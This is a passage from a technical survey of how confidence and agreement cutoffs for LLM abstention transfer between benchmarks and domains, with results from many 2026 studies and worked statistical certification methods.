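The same cutoff gave quite different error rates for the smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 36% to 43% of the answers that reached 0.8 agreement when it answered directly, depending on the group of students, and on 28% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, was wrong on 50%. On AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.46, compared with 0.89 on GPQA. Agreement also tracked correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for all three models.

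The 48% is only a rough estimate for any one system, because the students wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded which version of each model they reached. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version of GPT-4.1 and got similar results. Agreement reached 0.8 on 81% of the questions, and overall accuracy was 48%. Three newer Claude models answered the same 48 questions ten times each. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, 43% were wrong for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) reports the same overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which a model's repeated answers agree strongly but are often wrong.

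### Favourite wrong answers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the students' data to find out where agreement on wrong answers comes from. One explanation is that the model tends to repeat a particular wrong answer to each question across samples. To test this, they used some students' runs to estimate the relative likelihood of each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent samples with those likelihoods and compared them with other students' runs.

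Converting their results back into agreement rates gives an average of about 0.87 for the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 got wrong. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the average would have been just under 0.4. Using its estimated preferences among those options instead gives 0.79, so GPT-4.1's preference for particular wrong answers explains most of the agreement.

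On AIME, the preferences reproduced only 59% to 78% of the agreement. Some of the rest may come from differences between the students' prompts, since a prompt that suggests one misreading would shift a whole run. When Zhang and colleagues tested five newer open models with the same prompt and settings, the preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

Extra samples reduce random error in the agreement score, but they don't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.85, the agreement rate approaches 0.85 as the number of samples grows, so with enough samples the answer almost always passes a cutoff of 0.8.

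Different models also share some of their most frequent wrong answers. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong. About five matches would be expected from how often each model picks each letter. For Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some agreement on multiple-choice tests has little to do with the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and asked the models again. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely. Both models also chose option D less often than they should have, regardless of its content. A preference for certain positions raises the agreement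 rate on multiple-choice questions but cannot exist on open-ended ones, so a cutoff tuned on multiple-choice questions is partly adjusted to a bias that open-ended questions lack.

Agreement can also be too low. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that correct answers to the same question can differ. Suppose a model is asked to name a drug that reduces fever and answers paracetamol in five samples and ibuprofen in the other five. Every answer is right, but the agreement rate is 0.5. Trivia questions usually have one accepted answer, so a cutoff tuned on them would make the system decline many questions that have several right answers, and the developer would see only a fall in coverage.

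### A score with few levels

With ten samples, the agreement rate can take at most ten values. Any cutoff above 0.7 and up to 0.8 has the same effect, but a cutoff just over 0.8 makes the model also abstain on every question with exactly eight matching answers. A small mismatch between two domains may therefore make no difference, or it may change the decision on every question at one agreement level.

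Gu and colleagues measured the effect of this within one dataset, GSM8K. With only four solutions per problem, plain agreement took four distinct values, while the weighted vote took 881 across 1,300 questions. At a 5% error target, R1-Qwen-1.5B answered 34% of the questions with plain agreement and made errors on 1.9%. With the weighted vote, it answered 62% and made errors on 4.1%. Plain agreement left most of the permitted errors unused because lowering the cutoff to the next level would have exceeded the limit.

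A cutoff already set at full agreement, as with Gemma on MATH, cannot be made stricter. How strict full agreement is also depends on the number of samples. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.8 is unanimous in 41% of sets of four samples but in only 3% of sets of 16. A rule such as "answer only if all samples agree" therefore cannot be copied to a system that draws fewer samples, even for the same questions.

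### Does agreement hold up better than other signals?

Even if an agreement cutoff does not transfer well, it might still transfer better than a cutoff on another signal. Two studies from 2026, one by Althoubi and one on financial text, compare agreement with other signals on several kinds of material.

Althoubi compared how well signals ranked answers on MATH-500 and on the four other benchmarks combined. The AUROC of agreement was lower on the other benchmarks for seven of the eight models, by 0.09 to 0.17, and essentially unchanged for the eighth. The AUROC of output length, also a black-box signal, was lower by 0.08 to 0.22 for every model. The probability of the answer's own text, which is not a black-box signal, ranked answers better on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500 for six models. Agreement was therefore not the most stable signal, but it was the strongest single one overall.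 A learned combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, did no better than agreement alone on the other benchmarks.

Part of agreement's decline reflects multiple-choice guessing. A lucky guess looks exactly like an unlucky one, so no signal taken from the model's output can rank the two. Suppose a model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. The best possible AUROC is then the share of right answers that the model knew, plus half the share that it guessed:

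highest possible AUROC = *K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA right. By this calculation, it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed more than half of those it got right, which puts the limit at 0.735. Its agreement score reached 0.605, which is still poor but much closer to the limit than to a perfect score. The limit is approximate because real models also have partial knowledge.

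These results concern ranking. Althoubi did not set a cutoff on MATH-500 and count the errors it let through on GPQA. Althoubi does state that a threshold fails to transfer even when the ranking holds, but the evidence comes from moving a learned combination of signals between model families, not between kinds of question. In the worst case, calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.34.

Agreement had its best result in the other study, *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. They then tested it on about 300 texts each of filings, financial news and general tweets. A name's agreement score was the share of five sampled outputs that contained it.

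| Signal | AUROC: filings | AUROC: news | AUROC: tweets | Calibration error: filings | Calibration error: news | Calibration error: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the name's text | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Agreement hardly changed on either measure, while the probability of the whole output went from ranking names best on filings to ranking them worst on tweets. Agreement had less room to get worse, since it ranked names worst of the three on filings, and the probability of the name's text still ranked them better than agreement did on both news and tweets. But agreement had by far the lowest calibration error on every dataset. Calibration lets a fixed cutoff mean the same thing on different datasets, so this low error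 looks promising for moving a cutoff.

Two details count against that reading. When the system kept the 80% of names with the highest agreement, 52% of those it kept were wrong on filings, 65% on news and 64% on tweets. Agreement ranked the names about equally well in all three datasets, but the model made more mistakes outside filings. The average calibration error also hid a failure on news and tweets, where accuracy fell instead of rising in the group of names with the highest agreement, which is the group a strict cutoff keeps. In all five samples, the model tended to mark prominent capitalised words as people or organisations, whether or not they were.

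Zheng and colleagues fixed their cutoffs on filings before running the tests, but they report errors at set levels of coverage, not at those cutoffs. Their results show that the ranking and average calibration were stable, but not whether a cutoff was. They warn that anyone who wants a given precision, such as 80%, must check precision above the chosen cutoff on data from the domain where the system will run.

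## Stated-confidence cutoffs across tasks

A stated confidence is meant to be the probability that an answer is right, unlike an agreement rate. If it were calibrated on every task, developers could use a rule such as "answer if at least 80% sure" on all of them without tuning a cutoff.

How often a model is right when it states 80% confidence depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open and commercial models on reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A fixed cutoff would therefore tend to be too loose for hard questions and too strict for easy ones. Agreement cutoffs moved between GSM8K and MATH mostly had the same problem. *BAS* (2026) found that the stated confidence of large models was almost perfectly calibrated on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, but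 that even the best models were severely overconfident on some harder tasks. Feng and colleagues found a similar spread with Mistral-7B.

Recalibration can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy again, but according to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), each task needs its own recalibration.

### One cutoff on two datasets

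Hardly anyone seems to have tuned a stated-confidence cutoff on one dataset and counted the errors on another, though many researchers have measured the calibration of stated confidence on several datasets.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a method called chain-of-self-questioning, in which a model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. The system answers if the average is at least 0.9. Şenol applied this cutoff to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and to 300 questions from Natural Questions. Şenol fixed the cutoff in advance and did not tune it on either dataset, so this is not strictly a transfer, but it does show the effect of the same cutoff on both datasets.

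Eleven models answered TruthfulQA, and five of them also answered Natural Questions. The middle column below is calculated from those five models' results.

| | TruthfulQA, 11 models | TruthfulQA, same 5 models | Natural Questions, 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 87% | 87% | 59% |
| Coverage | 87.6% | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| Selective error | 10.3% | 10.5% | 33.0% |
| Confident-error rate | 8.9% | 9.1% | 27.4% |

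Selective error tripled from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions, while coverage fell by less than six percentage points. The whole increase in error is due to Natural Questions being harder. Without abstaining, the five models gave about 7 right answers for each wrong one on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on Natural Questions. With the cutoff, they gave 8.6 and 2.0. The cutoff improved the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 1.2 on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on Natural Questions, so it worked slightly better on the harder questions but was a weak filter on both datasets. When the models had to answer every question, they correctly answered 69% of the TruthfulQA questions that the system declined.

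These figures are only roughly comparable. TruthfulQA was multiple-choice, while Natural Questions required free-text answers, which were matched by meaning, and the accuracy without abstention comes from a different prompt. Oddly, eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, got between 89.0% and 89.2% of the TruthfulQA questions right when answering directly. Şenol describes the transfer of cutoffs between datasets as unresolved.

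Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tuned on one dataset and tested on another, but used P(True), which requires token probabilities. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training. Moon fitted a curve that converts P(True) into an estimated probability of being right, then had the system answer only if the estimate was above 0.75. If the estimates were calibrated, fewer than 25% of the answers would be wrong.

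With a curve fitted on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects. The paper's scores imply that about 48% of those answers were wrong. With a curve fitted on PopQA, it answered only 11% of TriviaQA questions and got about 11% of those wrong. The curve never changes the order of the answers, so the only problem was the position of the cutoff. It was too loose on PopQA and too strict on TriviaQA, a mismatch that also occurred between GSM8K and MATH.

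In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a confidence cutoff transferred well when the model was given 6 frames of each video instead of 18. The cutoff, about 0.7, was chosen to keep the error near 10% with 18 frames. The error was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. With fewer frames, the model's confidence dropped by about enough to keep the error steady at the same cutoff. However, the experiment changed the number of frames, not the kind of question.

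### A fixed cutoff of 0.9 on a model that writes no text

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested a commercial model that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question and generates no text. These probabilities are not stated confidences, but the study shows how much the error at one cutoff can vary between benchmarks. They counted the errors among answers with a probability of at least 0.9. The benchmarks included WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, which test hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and LitQA2, which covers the biology literature.

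| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 85% | 67% | 3.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 63% | 28% | 7.5% |
| LitQA2 | 40% | 11% | 38.1% |

A calibrated probability would have kept all three error rates at or below 10%. The LitQA2 figure comes from only 21 answers, 8 of them wrong, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is still 21%.

The errors in this table rise as base accuracy falls, but another benchmark, SeqQA, does not fit this pattern. Its base accuracy was 62%, about the same as WMDP-Cyber's, yet none of its answers above the cutoff was wrong. Pooling the benchmarks would have hidden these differences, because the calibration error was only 0.034 over all 6,020 questions, compared with 0.168 on LitQA2 alone.

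### Stated confidence comes in lumps

Models tend to use only a few values when they state their confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that four models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100% on GSM8K, often in multiples of five. With scores like these, a model with an 80% cutoff abstains on almost no questions.

Some models in Moon's study varied their stated confidence even less. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, stated a confidence of exactly 75 on 32% to 75% of the questions, depending on the stage of training. Raising the cutoff from 75 to 76 would make a system decline all of these questions instead of answering them. A one-point shift between domains could therefore reverse the decision on about a third or more of the questions. Seven of the 12 model versions stated 90% or more for at least 97% of their answers, although no version got more than 61%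 of the questions right. For those seven, a cutoff of 80% or 90% would have almost no effect.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted the distinct levels a cutoff can separate. They used nine models and three datasets of yes-or-no decisions: BoolQ (questions about a passage), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). They excluded two model-dataset pairs in which the model's output was often malformed, leaving 25. The table gives the number of stated-confidence levels for six of the models.

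| Model | BoolQ | MNLI | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer could choose among 11 levels for GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA, but on MNLI could only have the system answer everything, answer the higher-confidence of two groups, or answer nothing. For GPT-5 nano, the only options were to answer everything or nothing. Stated confidence still ranked the cases well, averaging 0.80 over the 25 combinations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibration cannot add levels, because answers that share a score before it still share one afterward.

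Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of building a score. The first was stated confidence. For the next four, they asked each model either ten sub-questions about a case or the same question in ten wordings, and combined the replies by simple averaging or with learned weights. The sixth recalibrated the learned sub-question score, and the seventh used the best three sub-questions, chosen in hindsight. The recalibrated score had at least 105 levels in every combination except the three with GPT-5 nano, where it still had only one level.

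However, these finer scores are harder to move between tasks. Sun and colleagues wrote separate sub-questions for each dataset and needed labelled cases to learn the weights. The effect on ranking also varied by dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, learned weights on ten wordings raised the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, from 0.80 to 0.95 on MNLI but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.79 on PubMedQA.

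Training can also change how many confidence levels a model uses. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much smoother curves of coverage against error than Damani and colleagues' method, on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. Smoother curves give a developer more cutoffs to choose from, but they do not show whether a particular cutoff carries over. By contrast, after Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 7B on TriviaQA to state calibrated confidence, two of them stated 29% confidence on about 99% or more of their answers. This improved their Brier score, because they had previously stated very high confidence almost every time, but it left no useful cutoff. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, used 14 different values, and a cutoff of 0.75 worked better than always abstaining.

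### Training on one family of tasks

The 2022 studies left open how well trained confidence carries over to other kinds of question, since the CalibratedMath tasks were all arithmetic. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on GSM8K and tested them on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). They sampled ten solutions to each training problem and used the percentage that were correct as the target for the model's stated confidence. They trained only the confidence statement, not the solution before it.

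| Model and test set | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 69% → 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 41% → 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 65% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 68% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.26 | 55% → 56% |
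| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.17 → 0.11 | 52% → 57% |

Calibration improved on every test set, and for the Llama model it became almost as good on the science questions in ARC-Challenge as on the training task. On MATH-500, a large gap remained for both models. About half of the Llama model's improvement on MATH-500 could come from its higher accuracy, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. A cutoff of 0.8 tuned on GSM8K would probably be a reasonable start on ARC-Challenge for the Llama model, but too low on MATH-500 for either model.

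*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) sorts benchmarks into two families: tasks that mainly require reasoning and tasks that mainly require finding or copying information. Training a model to state its confidence carried over within each family, and on reasoning tasks it often improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The training did not carry over from retrieval tasks to reasoning tasks, and training across families worsened both calibration and accuracy.

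The paper's explanation is that confidence refers to different things in the two families. A model may be unsure whether its reasoning is right in a reasoning task, and whether it has found the right evidence in a retrieval task. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to teach the model to treat these as separate kinds of uncertainty, which restored the transfer between families. If this explanation is right, tuning a cutoff of 0.8 on looking up facts in documents may reveal little about the error the same cutoff allows on mathematics, even after careful training.

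### Putting the cutoff in the prompt

A developer could also tell the model when to abstain and leave the decision to it. The instruction can name a cutoff directly or give a penalty for errors that implies one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability *c* of being right should then answer if

*c* − (1 − *c*)*λ* ≥ 0, or equivalently *c* ≥ *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

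A penalty of 1 gives a cutoff of 0.5, a penalty of 10 gives 0.91 and a penalty of 100 gives 0.99.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put error penalties between 0.1 and 100 in the prompt and tested models on GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither the share of questions declined nor the stated confidence changed much with the penalty on any benchmark. The models kept answering almost every question, which lowered their scores sharply on the two harder benchmarks, where they made many more errors. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

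When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the implied cutoff to each model's stated confidence, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved for all ten models. But with penalties of 10 or more, every model still averaged below zero, which is worse than never answering. The models' stated confidence was far too high for questions this hard. GPT-4.1 mini stated 91% on average, but its calibration error of 0.84 implies that it was right only about 7% of the time. Enforcing a cutoff outside the model ensures that the system follows it but does not correct overconfidence.

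Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *I-CALM* with a prompt that asked the model for its confidence, stated the payoffs and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, which implies a cutoff of 0.7. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, more than the 30% that a cutoff of 0.7 would allow if the model were calibrated. Applying a cutoff to its stated confidence, set so that it answered the same share of questions, gave a slightly lower error rate of 32.3%. The prompt did better than such a cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and Zong and colleagues report similar patterns on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions.

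They also tried asking the models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%, so the same instruction acted as a very different cutoff in each model. The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of any part of their own prompt.

Moon's prompt told models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated cutoff, and set the reward for abstaining to match. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but average abstention across the 12 model versions fell by 5.5 percentage points. Adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a cutoff of 0.75. With that line, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 still changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon suggests that this fits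 with the results of Zong and colleagues if models respond much more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the reward's size.

The instruction's effect also depended on the dataset. The table compares the final versions of the four models at a stated cutoff of 0.75, without the extra line. The errors are calculated from the paper's abstention rates and scores.

| Model | TriviaQA and PopQA: coverage | TriviaQA and PopQA: selective error | SimpleQA Verified: coverage | SimpleQA Verified: selective error |
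|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 30% | 44% | 12% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 95% | 38% | 76% | 89% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 95% | 46% | 89% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 90% | 49% | 82% | 94% |

All four models abstained more on the harder dataset, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to difficulty. But the increase was far too small, given that they get only 6% to 11% of these questions right without the rule. OLMo 3 abstained the most, on 176 of 200 questions, and got all 24 of its answers wrong.

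These models are small, and larger ones may comply better. The rule's wording comes from an earlier study in which, Moon notes, four frontier models did abstain more as the stated cutoff rose. At cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Training a model to follow stated cutoffs helped only partly. When Moon trained OLMo 3 on trivia questions with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a looser cutoff not used in training. A version trained on four cutoffs answered fewer questions as the cutoff rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75. But this behaviour was fragile, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93%.

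## Cutoffs with statistical guarantees, and resetting them with new labels

Phillips and colleagues kept the loosest cutoff that met their error limit on the tuning questions, but it may have done so partly by luck. Statistical certification allows for luck and works with any confidence score, black-box or not. However, it assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and moving from trivia to medicine breaks that assumption.

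### Certifying a cutoff

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a typical procedure. The developer first fixes a limit on selective error, a confidence level and a list of candidate cutoffs, and then follows four steps:

1. Run the system on a set of labelled questions, the calibration questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
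2. At each cutoff, count the answers that pass and the wrong ones among them.
3. From these two counts, compute an upper confidence bound on the selective error.
4. Keep the loosest cutoff whose bound is no higher than the limit. If there is none, the limit is out of reach with this model and score, and the system answers nothing.

The usual bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose *n* answers pass and *k* of them are wrong. At 95% confidence, the bound is the error rate *r* for which

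probability of *k* or fewer wrong answers out of *n*, if each is wrong with probability *r* = 5%

If the real error rate were any higher than *r*, a count as low as *k* would be even less likely.

Testing several cutoffs raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cutoffs. The table applies it to the invented set of 100 questions introduced at the start, scaled up to 1,000.

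| Cutoff | Answered | Wrong | Observed selective error | Bound for one cutoff | Bound corrected for three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 760 | 220 | 28.9% | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.7 | 540 | 90 | 16.7% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | 20.3% | 21.6% |

None of the three cutoffs qualifies under a 20% limit after the correction, although the observed error is below 17% at two of them. With only the original 100 questions, even the uncorrected bound at a cutoff of 0.7 would be 27%.

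*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a less conservative remedy called fixed-sequence testing. The developer chooses an order in advance, tests each cutoff at the full 95% confidence and stops at the first failure. Any order is valid, but some work much better than others. Starting at 0.7 would certify that cutoff. Starting at 0.9, the strictest cutoff, would end the search at once, because fewer answers clear it and the bound, at 20.3%, is too high. In one of six runs of *SHIFT-JEV*, the search ended when the strictest cutoff failed, although later ones would have passed.

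The bound also assumes that answers are independent, but several answers to the same problem carry less information than the same number of independent answers. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By a standard formula, 100 such answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. When the paper kept one answer per problem, the Bonferroni correction certified nothing in any of 300 trials at the main error target, while testing in two fixed orders succeeded in 23 and 22 trials.

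### Bounding the average confident-error rate

Gu and colleagues used a different method, conformal risk control, which comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Applied to abstention, it limits the expected confident-error rate. The developer takes the loosest cutoff for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *n* is the number of calibration questions, including the declined ones, and *α* is the target.

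The method works because, if the new question and the *n* calibration questions all come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1. So a cutoff that lets through wrong answers on at most a share *α* of the *n* + 1 questions lets through a wrong answer on the new question with probability at most *α*. The developer doesn't yet know whether the new answer will be wrong, so the added 1 counts it as a wrong answer that gets through. This makes the cutoff at least as strict as it would be if the developer knew, and a stricter cutoff never lets through more wrong answers.

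That last step holds for the confident-error rate but not for selective error (the error rate among the answers given), which a stricter cutoff can raise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their basic rule can miss its target by almost any amount when a stricter cutoff can raise the quantity it controls. A developer who wants to limit selective error therefore needs a method such as the Clopper–Pearson procedure.

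The two guarantees also differ in how often a calibration set can produce a cutoff that is too loose. Certification at 95% confidence allows this for at most one calibration set in 20. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that conformal risk control averages over calibration sets as well as new questions. Many individual sets can therefore produce a cutoff that is too loose. When Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the hardest MATH problems with a 10% target, the confident-error rate averaged 9.4% but exceeded 10% for 40% of the calibration sets.

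Without the added 1, the average error was above the target in 18 of the 28 combinations of setup and target that Gu and colleagues tested. With it, the weighted vote exceeded the target in four combinations, by at most 0.7 percentage points, and plain agreement, a black-box signal, never exceeded it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* also combines this kind of guarantee with sampled answers, and uses the model itself to rate how similar the answers are. Its method kept errors within the bound on several question-answering datasets. It abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on a dataset with long answers, and did about as well as those methods on TriviaQA.

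### Where the argument fails in a new domain

In Dong and Shinnou's proof, the system declines each calibration question, answers it correctly or answers it wrongly, each with a fixed probability. The number of wrong answers among those given therefore has a binomial distribution, which the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. The bound applies to new questions only because the proof assumes that they have the same error rate as the calibration questions. In conformal risk control, the claim that the new question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 fails when, for example, the calibration questions are trivia and the new question is medical.

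More source labels do not help when the cutoff moves to a harder domain. In the earlier hypothetical source domain, 30 of 630 answers were wrong, which gives an upper bound of 6.4% on the selective error. Ten times as many labels with the same error rate would lower that bound to about 5.2%, but the selective error in the first harder target would still be 16.7%.

The assumption covers the system as well as the questions. Salem and colleagues tuned a cutoff for Qwen3-4B on science questions with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning on the same kind of questions. Selective error rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the cutoff with answers to the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the same change lowered the error to less than 5%, and resetting the cutoff let them answer more questions. A developer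 who changes the prompt therefore can't know in advance whether the old cutoff has become too loose or too strict.

### More hard questions than in calibration

The main experiment in Salem and colleagues' paper changed only the proportions of easy and hard questions. The same three models answered the 1,172 multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. The score was the probability of the chosen option, which requires more than black-box access to the model. The cutoff had to keep selective error at or below 10% with 95% confidence. The paper calls its rule conformal risk control, but it is the Clopper–Pearson procedure.

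Each of 500 trials split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half, and counted as a violation if the error on the test half was above 10%. Even without any shift, violations occurred in 11% of trials for Qwen and 9% for each of the other two models, when the maximum should have been 5%. The excess seems more likely to have come from trying 100 cutoffs without a correction, and from the measured error on a small test half sometimes exceeding the true rate by chance. The paper attributes it to the small calibration set, which makes the bound loose, but a loose bound should make violations rarer.

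They then calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested on a mixture of 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions. The table compares a single cutoff with separate cutoffs for the three difficulty groups.

| Model | One cutoff: violations | One cutoff: average error | Separate cutoffs: violations | Separate cutoffs: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 9.9% | 0% | 3.4% |
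| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 8.6% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 5.1% | 11% | 4.7% |

Qwen's average error was still just under the limit, so many of the violations in the 47% must have been small. They show that the safety margin had gone. This is less serious than the result of moving from GSM8K to MATH, where the errors were several times the target.

Separate cutoffs work here because the overall selective error is a weighted average of the groups' errors. If each group's error stays below 10%, so does the error of any mixture of the groups. Gemma is the exception, which the paper attributes to scores that rank its answers poorly.

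The definition of difficulty was partly circular, since a question counted as hard if the model's own score on it was low. Salem and colleagues repeated the test using a different model's score to measure difficulty. The failure does not depend on the circular definition, because a single cutoff still broke the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen, 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma. Separate cutoffs broke it in 2%, 2% and 7%.

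Much of the benefit may come from answering fewer questions. The paper's full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy, tries the cutoff for the narrowest group first and falls back on broader ones. Without any shift, it lowered Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% and Llama's from 70% to 48%, with no violations for either model. But when Salem and colleagues tightened a single cutoff until the model answered the same share of questions, that cutoff protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The hierarchy does find a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas a developer with a single cutoff would not know how far to tighten it.

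Separate cutoffs also require the calibration set to include every kind of question. In a more extreme test, the researchers calibrated on easy questions only and tested on hard ones, again using another model's score to define difficulty, and Qwen's error was 23.3%. When difficulty was defined by the model's own score, a cutoff calibrated on hard questions made the system abstain on every easy one. A cutoff tuned on easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error of 0.8%.

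### Moves between benchmarks, and targets that nobody could certify

Salem and colleagues also moved cutoffs from the harder MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge. For Llama, coverage on ARC was 28.8% with the MMLU-Pro cutoff and 69.5% with a cutoff tuned on ARC. As with the move from MATH to GSM8K, the cutoff set on harder questions was too strict for easier ones.

Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro cutoff. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, and no cutoff met the 10% limit for them on that dataset, so under the rule they were already declining every question before the move. We therefore can't learn from these two results how scores carry over, although the paper attributes them to a larger difference between the score distributions.

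The table gives Llama's coverage on ARC when the researchers added ARC labels.

| Calibration questions | No ARC labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro and ARC together | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

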